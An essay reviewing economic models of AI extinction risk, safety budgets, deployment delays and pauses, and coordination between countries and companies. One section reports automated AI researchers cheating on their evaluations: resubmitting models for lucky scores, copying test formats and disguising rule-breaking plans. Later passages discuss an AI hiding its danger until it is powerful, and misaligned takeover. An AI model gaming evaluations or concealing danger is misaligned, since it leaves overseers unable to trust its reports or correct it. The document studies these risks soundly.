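Gan considers a regulator who must fix the division of computing power before knowing how safety research works. In his tests, not knowing whether safety work speeds up capabilities does more harm than not knowing whether it is unproductive. With one of his budgets, not knowing about the speed-up can leave the chance of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed choice would. Finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce that worst case at all. Safety work that also advances capabilities delays progress less and so harms customers less,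 which means a regulator who knew about the speed-up could have fit more safety work within the same budget.

### Can computing power replace researchers?

If AI systems could do alignment research themselves, the shortage of people would matter less. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic that tested this on ten known problems, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and answering harmful requests when tricked by "jailbreak" prompts.

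For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to train a small model, ran the training and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on several public tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The automated researchers never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

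The top-scoring method improved the model's behavior on all ten problems, including on a test whose score the automated researchers had not been trying to improve. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. 28 human researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The automated researchers beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. Starting them from a human idea did not affect their performance.

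Automated researchers also cost much less than human ones. Each costs about $4 an hour to run, so five of them working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips used for training. One idea from a human researcher could cost $1,200. At these prices, $1 billion would pay for about 3,300 human researchers for a year or keep 28,000 automated ones running day and night for the same period. Anthropic already had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform in August, according to Soni. A company like this could quickly expand its safety research by assigning more agents to it, if there were enough useful work they could do.

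However, the comparison with humans is weaker than it sounds. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated ones kept the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved the model and preserved its abilities. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest, and suggest having people choose what to measure, automated researchers search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

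A second experiment was closer to the situation that matters, in which a weaker AI has to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Its training used only about 2,400 examples. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit, and the researchers didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

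The automated researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often they resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. Some copied the format of a test or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the winning methods came from cheating, but these systems were not trying hard to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might manipulate the tests themselves.

The study is good evidence that money and computing power can bring quick progress on failures that researchers already know how to measure. It doesn't show how much extinction risk this removes, because nobody may have a test for the failures most likely to cause extinction. Some may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, which makes each experiment slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that this may make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.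 If so, cheap automated research might speed up capabilities more than safety.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes another danger of automating alignment research, even if the automated researchers are honest. Much of the research requires judgments that are hard to check, such as whether the evidence shows that a new system is safe. The research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would know not to rely on research that failed to find a solution, but a hidden error would leave them confident in a system that was not aligned and more willing to deploy it. Spending more on this kind of research could therefore raise the risk of extinction.

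## When is waiting better than spending?

More money can't speed up some safety work, because new researchers need years of training and long experiments can't finish early. A planner who can't buy enough safety this year might therefore prefer to deploy the AI later. Jones's models omit this option. In his deployment model, the planner deploys the AI now or never, and in his budget model, the AI arrives on a fixed date whatever anyone spends.

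### The price of a year

We can add a one-year delay to the deployment model, with θ = 2, v = 6, and growth of 10 percent with the AI against 2 percent without it. If the AI works, deploying it today gives total welfare of 341.7. Deploying it a year from now gives 341.0, because people miss a year of fast growth and so consume about 8 percent less in every later year. The loss of 0.65 is equivalent to each person losing about 40 days of life at today's standard of living. For an AI that is already almost safe, the planner should accept this loss if the extra year lowers the extinction risk by about 0.2 percentage points or more.

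If the AI would also halve mortality, some people it would have saved die during the delay. The loss rises to 2.9, or about six months of life per person, and the delay has to lower the risk by about 0.7 points to be worthwhile.

Waiting costs less when the AI is dangerous, because everyone gets to live through the extra year before facing the gamble. If the AI only raises growth, the fall in risk that justifies a year's delay is

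[(1 − p) × 6.60 − 5.95]/335

Here 6.60 is the welfare lost when a successful AI starts a year later, 5.95 is the welfare people enjoy while they wait, and 335 is the value today of a successful deployment next year. The table gives the results, with the share of the original risk in brackets.

| Risk if deployed now | Fall needed, growth only | Fall needed, mortality also halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.18 points (18%) | 0.64 points (64%) |
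| 2% | 0.16 points (8%) | 0.62 points (31%) |
| 4% | 0.12 points (3%) | 0.58 points (14%) |
| 10% | Planner rejects the AI | 0.46 points (5%) |
| 20% | Planner rejects the AI | 0.26 points (1%) |

If the AI would extend lives and its extinction risk is 1 percent, a year of safety work has to remove almost two-thirds of that risk to justify the delay. At a risk of 20 percent, almost any reduction is enough.

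Delaying transformative AI by a year reduces welfare as much as giving up 65 percent of one year's consumption in small installments, which for the United States is about $12 trillion. A month's delay is equivalent to losing about $1 trillion, or nearly $5 trillion if the AI would halve mortality. Any safety program that costs less than this and removes as much risk as a month's delay is better than waiting, so the planner should fund the good projects first. But the field may be able to use only a few billion dollars a year at present. Once the good projects are funded, the planner can reduce risk further only by waiting.

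### How long to wait

How long to delay depends on what else could go wrong in the meantime. Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs the danger from AI against the chance that some other catastrophe ends civilization first. In the model, a planner waits until the chance of a safe launch is growing no faster than this background hazard. If the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, a year's delay is worthwhile whenever it lowers the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to accept.

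Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the years of life of people alive today, which makes delay a much greater loss. Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left, which corresponds to a yearly death rate m₀ of 2.5 percent. A successful superintelligence would lower the rate to m₁, the rate for a healthy 20-year-old, which is about 0.07 percent and implies a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the extinction risk is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

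Bostrom then supposes that safety work removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year. If r is the continuous rate of decline, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Beyond that point, ordinary deaths cost more years of life than further safety work saves. The next table applies his formula.

| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
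|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | None | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | None | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waits are longest when progress is moderate, because waiting achieves too little if progress is very slow, and the work is soon done if it is very fast.

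This impatience comes mostly from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, and safety work removed 10 percent of the risk each year, the planner would launch at a risk of 6 percent instead of 19. If the risk started at 20 percent, the planner would wait almost 11 years instead of 8 months.

Bostrom also tries versions in which extra years count for less as a life gets longer, since few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left. With the curvature he takes from health economics, this change alone lowers the 97 percent cutoff only to about 93 percent. He notes in a footnote that the risk can be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. Then, under the now-or-never rule, a launch would be acceptable even if it were certain to kill 96 of every 100 people, provided the other four lived for 1,400 years. I think that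 is a good reason not to treat the rule as a guide to policy.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, finds arguments for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances, and counts Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* among them. One commenter on the paper expected people to quote it as general support for acceleration. The reply was that concern for people now alive may be one part of a more plausible view, and so is worth studying separately. In his preface to the forum version, Bostrom says he planned a second analysis, aimed at minimizing extinction risk, but left it out for length. That analysis might well reach a different answer. In Bostrom's model, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers a small risk by about 2.5 percentage points, about 25 times the reduction needed in the example with a background hazard of 0.1 percent.

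### Pausing in a growth model

Houlden adds a pause to Jones's other model, in which the planner chooses how long to run the AI. The AI raises growth to 30 percent and carries an extinction hazard of 1 percent a year. A six-month pause before deployment lowers the hazard to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, while the economy grows at its usual 2 percent. In most cases Houlden tried, the pause lowered welfare, typically by a few tenths of a percent. It raised welfare, by up to 3.3 percent, only when utility was gently curved and either the discount rate was low or the pause lowered the hazard to 0.9 percent.

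Houlden then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the hazard falling by 10 or 20 percent a year during the pause. The original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years, but none when utility was more sharply curved. In August 2025, Houlden announced that the code had mistakenly been finding local optima, which are better than similar choices but not the best overall. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original table missed.

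A new calculation shows that the correction matters. With θ = 2, v = 6, a discount rate of 2 percent and a hazard that falls by 10 percent a year, the best pause is about 14 years, and it raises total welfare by about 1 percent. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the best pause is two and a half years and is hardly better than no pause. Houlden's planner can be so patient partly because nobody in the model dies while waiting for the AI.

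Houlden acknowledges that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless it comes with investment in safety. In the model, though, the hazard falls at the same rate whether or not anyone pays for safety research.

### What happens during the pause

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models how an AI company uses its computing power while it waits. His scenario starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control. As in his other paper, Gan relies on the AI Futures Project's judgment that a more careful approach would lower the risk to 40 percent. Here he treats that approach as a 12-month pause at the start, and infers that a month of safety research using 5 percent of the company's computing power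 removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

By Gan's formulas, a year's pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 57 percent if the company gave all its computing power to customers, because it would then learn about safety only half as fast as usual. If it instead moved the half that normally goes to capability research into safety, it would learn more than twice as fast as usual, and the chance would fall to about 15 percent. The exact numbers are unreliable because they rest on an untested judgment, but a year's pause is expensive, and pausing without safety work is clearly a poor use of that time.

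After a pause, a company also needs a smaller share of its computing power to catch up. In the scenario, computing power quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late can follow the original development path with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use the rest for safety or to serve customers. At the assumed productivity, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss to customers begins with 7.5 months of safety research, and they lose 4.1 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

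Bostrom sees a danger in the same growth of computing power. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively when the pause ends, and people would have had less time to get used to weaker systems. Gan's plan avoids this because the company sticks to the old pace after the pause. The plan would need a rule that still bound the company once it could go much faster.

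Gan also shows that a promise of safety by a fixed date could be impossible to keep. Suppose a regulator caps the whole industry's hazard at about 5 percent a month and allows development to run at most a year late. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule can meet both conditions.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for slower progress in capabilities, which he thinks could give safety work another year or two. To be worthwhile in Jones's model, a two-year delay would have to lower a small extinction risk by about 0.4 percentage points, or by 1.3 points if the AI would halve mortality. In Bostrom's model, it would have to lower the risk by about 5 points, which is possible only if the risk is at least that high. Amodei also argues, according to Gan, that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few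 years ago. If that trend continues, a year of delay will improve safety more later than it would now.

Bostrom reaches a similar view by dividing the future at the point when a system capable of superintelligence exists. Researchers can study only weaker systems until then, but afterwards they can test that system and use it to help with their work. He therefore expects very fast progress for weeks or months after that point, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once the system exists, and sometimes it is worth hurrying through the earlier period to get there sooner.

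### Growing rich enough to be safe

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on what AI can do for medicine. They first consider dangers that come from having a technology, such as nuclear weapons, and that last as long as the world stays at that level of development. If society passes through a dangerous level twice as fast, it faces the danger for half as long. If it stayed there forever, even a small continuing danger would make catastrophe nearly certain.

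This helps only if later technology is safer, and their main model explains why it might be. Technology A sets the most that people could consume. They actually consume a fraction x of it and give up the rest for safety, so consumption is C = A × x. The extinction hazard is

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β, with β greater than both α and 1

Better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same, and giving up consumption lowers it. Suppose that α is 1, β is 2 and technology improves tenfold. If people consume the same fraction as before, the hazard also rises tenfold. If they cut the fraction to 32 percent of its old level, the hazard doesn't change and they still consume about three times as much as before. If they keep consuming the same amount, the hazard falls by 90 percent.

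How much safety would they choose? At the best policy, the consumption people would gain from slightly laxer rules is worth exactly as much as the added risk to the future. If V is the welfare expected from the rest of the future, this gives

hazard = C^(1−θ)/(β × V)

With θ = 2, doubling consumption cuts the chosen hazard by at least half, as long as V doesn't fall. The hazard may rise at first, while people are poor and adopt every useful technology, and then fall as they grow richer. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings the safe period forward, and the prospect of a better future also makes people more careful today.

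Jones's deployment model contains a version of the same effect. At θ = 2, the planner accepts a 4.9 percent risk in exchange for 10 percent growth. After 35 years of ordinary growth, when consumption has doubled, the planner would accept a risk of only 2.4 percent.

However, faster growth doesn't always lower the total risk. Some dangers come from developing a technology, as when a laboratory runs an experiment that could go catastrophically wrong. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, running them sooner doesn't change the total risk, and only giving some of them up lowers it. Running many at once may be more dangerous than running them one by one, in which case faster growth raises the risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes this qualification from the latest version of the paper but still concludes that pausing merely prolongs the danger.

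Speeding up only the dangerous technologies can also be disastrous. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the hazard is proportional to technology, but protective measures improve with time alone and divide the hazard by (1 + t)². The total hazard over all time is finite if technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, so humanity may survive, but it is infinite if technology grows like (1 + t)^1.5, which makes catastrophe certain. Their general case for speed therefore applies to progress across the board, not to a rush to build more capable AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that if transformative AI is near, it could be quite valuable to spend several years on "differential technological development," which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

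Early drafts of the paper drew two other objections. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubted that rushing through the dangerous period would work if the risk at its peak, perhaps from advanced AI, was high enough, and preferred to lower that peak by spending a larger share of resources on safety. Another, in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, pointed out that countries may buy dangerous weapons for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy can make acceleration dangerous.

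In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that when growth is below the rate that minimizes total risk, faster growth increases both consumption and safety, so there is no tradeoff between them. But a planner can't tell from this whether AI-driven growth of 10 or 30 percent would be above that rate.

### Learning by using it

A planner may also want to wait because nobody knows how dangerous the AI is. In a 2024 paper, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how fast to adopt a new technology while society is still learning about its harms. When some of the harm is irreversible, each further step in adoption limits people's ability to act on what they learn later. The planner should therefore start small, in uses that people can still abandon, and expand as the evidence improves. There would be little reason to hold back if people could just withdraw a technology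 that turned out badly.

A trial before deployment can change the planner's decision, as an example with numbers from Jones's model shows. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an AI would kill everyone if widely deployed. At θ = 2, without medical benefits, expected welfare is 307.5 if the planner deploys it and 325 if she never does, so she rejects it. Now suppose she can first run it for a year in a few closely watched uses, too limited to cause extinction. If the AI is dangerous, the trial has a 60 percent chance of revealing that. If the trial reveals no danger, the probability that the AI is dangerous falls to 4.3 percent, which is low enough for her to deploy it. Expected welfare with the trial is 326.6, higher than if she deploys immediately or never deploys.

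In this example, the planner would have learned nothing from a complete halt. But a trial helps only if a dangerous AI shows that it is dangerous while it is still weak. If it behaved well until it had the power to do harm, a trial with no sign of danger would be no evidence of safety. A planner who trusted the trial would deploy while the risk was still 10 percent, and expected welfare would fall back to 307.5.

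Bostrom includes tests of this kind in one version of his model. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so the tests can reveal a very risky system but barely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The planner then does better to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing than to fix a launch date in advance.

### What makes the risk fall?

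In Houlden's model, a long, complete halt to AI can be worthwhile even with no new safety research, because the AI gets safer every year anyway. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would object if the halt also stopped growth, because the world would stay exposed to its existing dangers without getting richer. If people learn about the danger only by using the AI, they would learn nothing during such a halt.

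If Growiec and Prettner are right that a takeover by misaligned AI can't be undone, people have to solve alignment at the first attempt, which is a strong reason not to count on later wealth or experience. A society that became rich through AI might be willing to pay a great deal for safety, but by then it might no longer be in charge. People also can't learn from an accident that nobody survives. Wealth and experience help only if they come from AI systems too weak to take over.

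The best evidence on what money can do is Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, which improved a model's behavior on ten known problems within days. For failures like these, a planner should buy more computing power before considering delay. For failures that appear only in much more capable systems, money may achieve little until such a system exists. The most useful time to wait is then between building the system and deploying it widely. Even a few months' delay at that stage would cost trillions of dollars by Jones's figures. It would improve safety much only if the company that built the system moved its computing power into safety research for the whole pause.

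## What does a single representative agent leave out?

A company that paused for safety research would bear most of the cost of the delay, while everyone alive would share the benefit. This problem doesn't arise in the models, because one planner decides for everybody. The planner considers the welfare of a single average person and treats the end of humanity as a large number of separate deaths. Economists infer that person's attitude to large risks from attitudes to much smaller ones. Relaxing these assumptions can make the planner either more willing to take risks or more cautious.

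### Dying together

Jones's planner considers a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as bad as the certain death of one person in ten. In a 2017 article, the economists Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich discuss "catastrophe aversion", a stronger dislike of deaths that come all at once.

Growiec and Prettner argue that people may accept a risk of their own death more readily than humanity would accept the same risk of extinction. They use a kind of evolutionary reasoning from work by Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson. Suppose that each member of a population leaves either one or three offspring, with equal chances. If their luck is independent, the population doubles every generation and grows about a millionfold in twenty. If everyone has one offspring in bad generations and three in good ones, the population typically triples only every two generations and grows about 59,000-fold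 in twenty. If everyone has no offspring in bad generations, the population dies out the first time one occurs.

The example simplifies the biology. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, find conditions under which shared risk to fertility at young ages speeds up population growth, while the same risk at old ages slows it. Also, even if evolution explains why people have a preference, it doesn't follow that a planner should adopt it.

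Shared risk may also make people less patient. Robson and Samuelson (2009) show in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* that shared uncertainty about survival favors higher discount rates. Collins gives the example in *Impatience and aggregate risk* of a population that either doubles or dies out each year. Evolution can act only on the populations that survive, and in those, early offspring multiply fastest.

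Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of extinction makes people discount the future more, which gives them less reason to invest in protecting it. Whether this is true depends on how much the investment reduces the risk. At a discount rate of 2 percent, cutting an extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year to zero adds 2.4 discounted years of life, while cutting a hazard of 1 percent to 0.9 percent adds 1.1. But halving the hazard adds 1.2 years if it starts at 0.1 percent and 6.7 if it starts at 1 percent. Their conclusion therefore holds when spending removes a fixed amount of risk, but not when it removes a fixed share of a small risk.

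Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, make a different case for caution. The usual welfare sum is neutral about risk to the total, so a gamble between a very short future and a very long one is as good as its average. They apply a second curve to the total itself:

value = (1 − exp(−ε × total welfare))/ε

A higher ε means a stronger dislike of risk to the total. In the climate model, switching to this formula affected policy about as much as multiplying the hazard of collapse by 100.

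That factor overstates how much comes from disliking risk. Suppose consumption is constant and the world faces a small fixed hazard h. If both planners discount future consumption at the same overall rate r, the usual planner values a small cut in the hazard at u/(u′ × r) and the other planner at u/(u′ × h). With r at 2 percent and h at 0.02 percent, the second value is 100 times the first. But the usual planner would reach the same value by setting her impatience to zero, because r would then equal h. The formula of Bommier and colleagues contains no impatience, which allows it to give the distant future so much weight.

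Milder aversion has a smaller effect. Suppose the planner maximizes the expected square root of total welfare. A 10 percent chance of extinction is then as bad as the certain death of 19 percent of the population. At θ = 2, Jones's cutoff for 10 percent growth falls from 4.9 to 2.5 percent, and the cutoff with halved mortality falls from 29 to 16 percent. In the budget model, the value of survival at most doubles.

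However, this planner sometimes acts against everyone's wishes. She would accept the certain death of a randomly chosen 15 percent of people to avoid a 10 percent chance of extinction, even though this raises each person's risk of death from 10 to 15 percent. If people care only about their own survival, they would all vote against her. They might vote differently if they also cared about their descendants or human history, but the planner could count those losses directly, without a general dislike of shared risk.

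Growiec and Prettner suggest that any extra weight on extinction would add to the discount rate. In their main case, θ = 1.5, this would have the wrong effect, because their planner accepts at least as much immediate risk when the discount rate is higher. Extra aversion to a danger from AI should lower the value of the world with AI, but a higher discount rate also lowers the value of the world without it.

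### From small risks to large ones

Shulman and Thornley note that the value of a statistical life is typically estimated from risks of about 1 in 10,000. Jones applies such a value, $10 million per life, to a 1 percent risk. The same value implies that a person would pay $1 million to avoid a 10 percent risk, which is more than most people could ever raise.

The next table shows how much someone with θ = 2 would pay. This person consumes $56,000 a year and has 40 years left to live, which are worth 180 times their annual consumption.

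| Risk of death removed | At $10 million per life | Paid in one year | Total if paid over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $990 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $36,000 | $96,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $53,000 | $695,000 |

Each dollar people give up hurts more than the last, so the amount they would pay to remove a risk rises more slowly than the risk itself. An individual can soften this effect a great deal by borrowing from others and spreading the payments over a lifetime. The world as a whole can't, because this decade's safety research has to use this decade's workers and computers. Multiplying a 10 percent extinction risk by $10 million implies that people would give up 122 percent of their income over ten years to remove it. Accounting for the growing burden of each dollar lowers the figure to 55 percent. Jones's full model includes this effect, so the overestimate mainly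 affects shortcuts that use the simple multiplication.

The person in the table would accept a 10 percent risk of immediate death only if their consumption doubled for life, which is worth $2.2 million in extra spending. Above a risk of 18 percent, no amount of consumption would be enough. Income limits what people can pay for safety, but not what they can demand for giving it up. A planner who used $10 million per life for large risks would therefore overstate what people would pay to avoid those risks and understate the compensation they would need to accept them.

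These figures all come from the assumed shape of the utility curve. Wages for dangerous jobs can't show whether people would treat a 10 percent risk as the formula predicts. The workers who take those jobs may also mind danger less than others do, so values based on their wages may be too low. A higher value is also warranted for some deaths because they are worse than others. Shulman and Thornley note that American and British officials have recommended higher values for deaths from cancer than for accidents, and they suggest the same for deaths from nuclear winter or engineered pandemics.

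They also assess their own package of safety measures using a figure from medicine, $100,000 for a year of healthy life. At their highest discount rate, the benefit falls from $646 billion to $412 billion, which is only slightly more than the package's cost of up to $400 billion.

### Who takes the risk, and who gets the growth?

Jones expects poor people to be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI, because the value of a year of life rises with consumption. The table shows the size of the difference when his deployment model is applied to individual incomes, assuming θ = 2, growth of 10 percent instead of 2 percent, and no medical benefits.

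| Consumption today | Highest acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 21% |
| $20,000 | 10% |
| $40,000 (average in this calibration) | 4.9% |
| $80,000 | 2.4% |
| $200,000 | 1.0% |

Under log utility, the range is only from 42 to 32 percent. The 21 percent in the top row is also doubtful, because at θ = 2 the formula makes a year of life on $10,000 only half as good as one on $40,000. That ratio may reflect the choice of formula more than how good poor people's lives are.

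A single average agent also leaves out who receives the growth. Suppose half the population lives on $20,000 and half on $60,000. If everyone's consumption grows at 10 percent, a planner who adds up their welfare accepts an extinction risk of 6.6 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for one average person, because the poorer half gains so much. If only the richer half gets the faster growth, she accepts 1.7 percent. The poorer half would refuse any risk in that case, because they would face the same chance of extinction without benefiting from the faster growth.

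Poverty has the opposite effect on safety budgets. In the same model, a person living on $10,000 would pay about $7,500 for another year of life, compared with $240,000 for someone living on $40,000. A budget based on total willingness to pay would mostly reflect the wishes of the rich. Within the United States, agencies usually avoid this by using one value of life for everybody.

Age and illness matter mainly because of medicine. For growth alone, someone with ten years left would accept a smaller risk than someone with forty (4.3 percent against 6.5), since they have less time to enjoy it. But if AI also gave each of them eight more years, the older person would accept 46 percent and the younger one just under 20. A child with 80 years left would accept about 11 percent. A patient who would otherwise die within a year, and whom AI would give 30 more, would accept 97 percent. (These figures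 use θ = 2 and a personal discount rate of 1 percent.)

Such a patient can volunteer for a dangerous drug without putting anyone else at risk. With AI, the patient, the child and everyone else face the same extinction risk. The planner can find the level of risk that maximizes their total welfare, but many people will face a risk they would have refused, and some will lose a cure they would have gambled on. The average does not show this conflict, and the models do not specify who should have the right to impose the risk.

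### When nobody is the planner

Suppose a $100 billion safety program would lower extinction risk by an amount worth $300 billion to the world. A planner would fund it. A country with a quarter of the world's total value at stake would receive only $75 billion of the benefit, so it would lose money by paying for the program alone. A company whose owners and staff hold one ten-thousandth of the value at stake would receive $30 million. Nobody pays for the program, even though everyone agrees about the risk and what the program would achieve.

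Jones's budget model, with the lost consumption counted every year, shows how large the shortfall can be. Divide the world into four equal countries, and assume an extinction risk of 10 percent. Acting together, they would spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year and lower the risk to 6.7 percent. Acting alone, each country counts a quarter of the benefit of its own spending, so the first-order condition becomes

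1/(1 − s)² = ¼ × 4.23 × (1/2)^(10s)

Countries acting separately would spend about 0.6 percent of GDP, which leaves the risk at 9.8 percent. If the original risk were 5 percent, they would spend 8.3 percent of GDP together and nothing separately. Countries acting separately would start to spend only at a risk of about 9.5 percent, compared with 2.4 percent if they acted together.

Companies have even less reason to pay for alignment work. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most that amount, which is 1/3,400 of the $3.4 quadrillion value of American lives in the models. The threat of lawsuits doesn't add to its incentive, because nobody would be left to sue after extinction. Companies still do some safety work because reliable products sell better and many employees care about the danger, but neither motive makes them account for the whole loss.

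Politicians face a similar problem. Shulman and Thornley observe that many people would gain from a safer world, but whoever works for it bears much of the burden and receives little of the benefit. Because few voters are aware of the danger, an official who promotes safety can expect little reward.

Competition also discourages companies from reducing risk. Suppose a company could cut the risk from its system from 5 to 4 percent by waiting a year, but a rival would release an equally dangerous system in the meantime. The company would lose customers and the world would still face a 5 percent risk. All the companies might prefer that everyone waited, but each does better by releasing its system. Growiec and Prettner add that a single country could solve this problem at home and still fail if other countries carried on.

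The companies may not agree about the risk either. Shulman and Thornley point out that the developer who most underestimates the danger is the one most likely to deploy. If each of five companies independently has a one-in-five chance of wrongly judging its system safe enough to deploy, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one deploys. A planner who averaged the five judgments would make this mistake much less often.

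### Taxes, rules and shared costs

Jones thinks some government policy could almost certainly make everyone better off than they would be without intervention. He asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run most AI, and spend the money on safety research. The tax might slow the race a little by making computing power more expensive, and it would pay for research that companies have too little reason to fund. The industry invests roughly $1 trillion a year in data centers and chips, so a 10 percent tax on that investment would raise up to $100 billion a year, about the amount Jones has called easy to justify.

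Ideally, the government would tax risk instead of chips. A training run that added one in a million to the risk of extinction would impose an expected cost of $3.4 billion on Americans alone, however many chips it used. A chip tax applies the same rate to a hospital's image-recognition system and an attempt to build superintelligence. It also makes safety research more expensive unless the government exempts that research or refunds the tax. But officials can't yet measure how much risk a training run adds, though they can count chips.

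Rules could address the race more directly. If every company had to pass the same safety tests or devote the same share of computing power to safety, none would fall behind by complying. A national tax or rule would still leave a race between countries, because companies could build elsewhere and each government would consider mainly the benefits to its own citizens.

Countries could instead share the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion project that lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They conservatively estimate that this is worth $646 billion to the United States, which is less than the project costs. If other countries covered a little over a third of the cost, the United States would gain by paying the rest.

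Coalitions can be hard to hold together, though. If two of the four countries in the earlier example agreed to act as one, each would spend about 13 percent of GDP, and the risk would fall to 8.1 percent. The other two would cut their spending from 0.6 percent to zero and still benefit from the lower risk. Each member would be tempted to leave and do the same, so the agreement would need to penalize leaving or provide some benefit that only members received.

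### Fates other than extinction

AI might also leave people alive but permanently powerless. Growiec and Prettner describe a world in which people gradually lose their purpose and their ties to one another while machines make the decisions. In another scenario, people come to depend on an AI that suddenly stops working, and the survivors have to rebuild with whatever technology they still understand. Even an AI that tried to promote human welfare might harm many people. If it maximized average welfare, for example, it might keep the population small by restricting births or even by killing.

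A planner can include a mild version of disempowerment. In Jones's deployment model at θ = 2, the cutoff for 10 percent growth is 4.9 percent. If failure leaves everyone with half of today's flow utility instead of killing them, the cutoff rises to 8.7 percent, because failure does less harm.

Lives worse than death don't fit, since the models set death at zero and make it the worst possible outcome. If failure brought a loss of welfare X below zero, the cutoff would be

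p* = (U(AI) − U(no AI))/(U(AI) + X)

If the bad future were as far below death as the good one is above it, the cutoff would fall to 2.4 percent. If it were ten times as far below, the cutoff would be 0.4 percent. Even if only one failure in ten were that bad and the rest were extinction, the cutoff would be 2.4 percent.

The evidence on wages and purchases doesn't show how large X should be, because it measures only what people would give up to avoid dying. X also has no natural limit. A person who dies loses at most the rest of their life, but a future of suffering could last much longer than the lives it replaced and involve many more people. The utility formula doesn't help either, because it would count very poor survivors of a collapse as worse off than the dead, even if they were glad to be alive.
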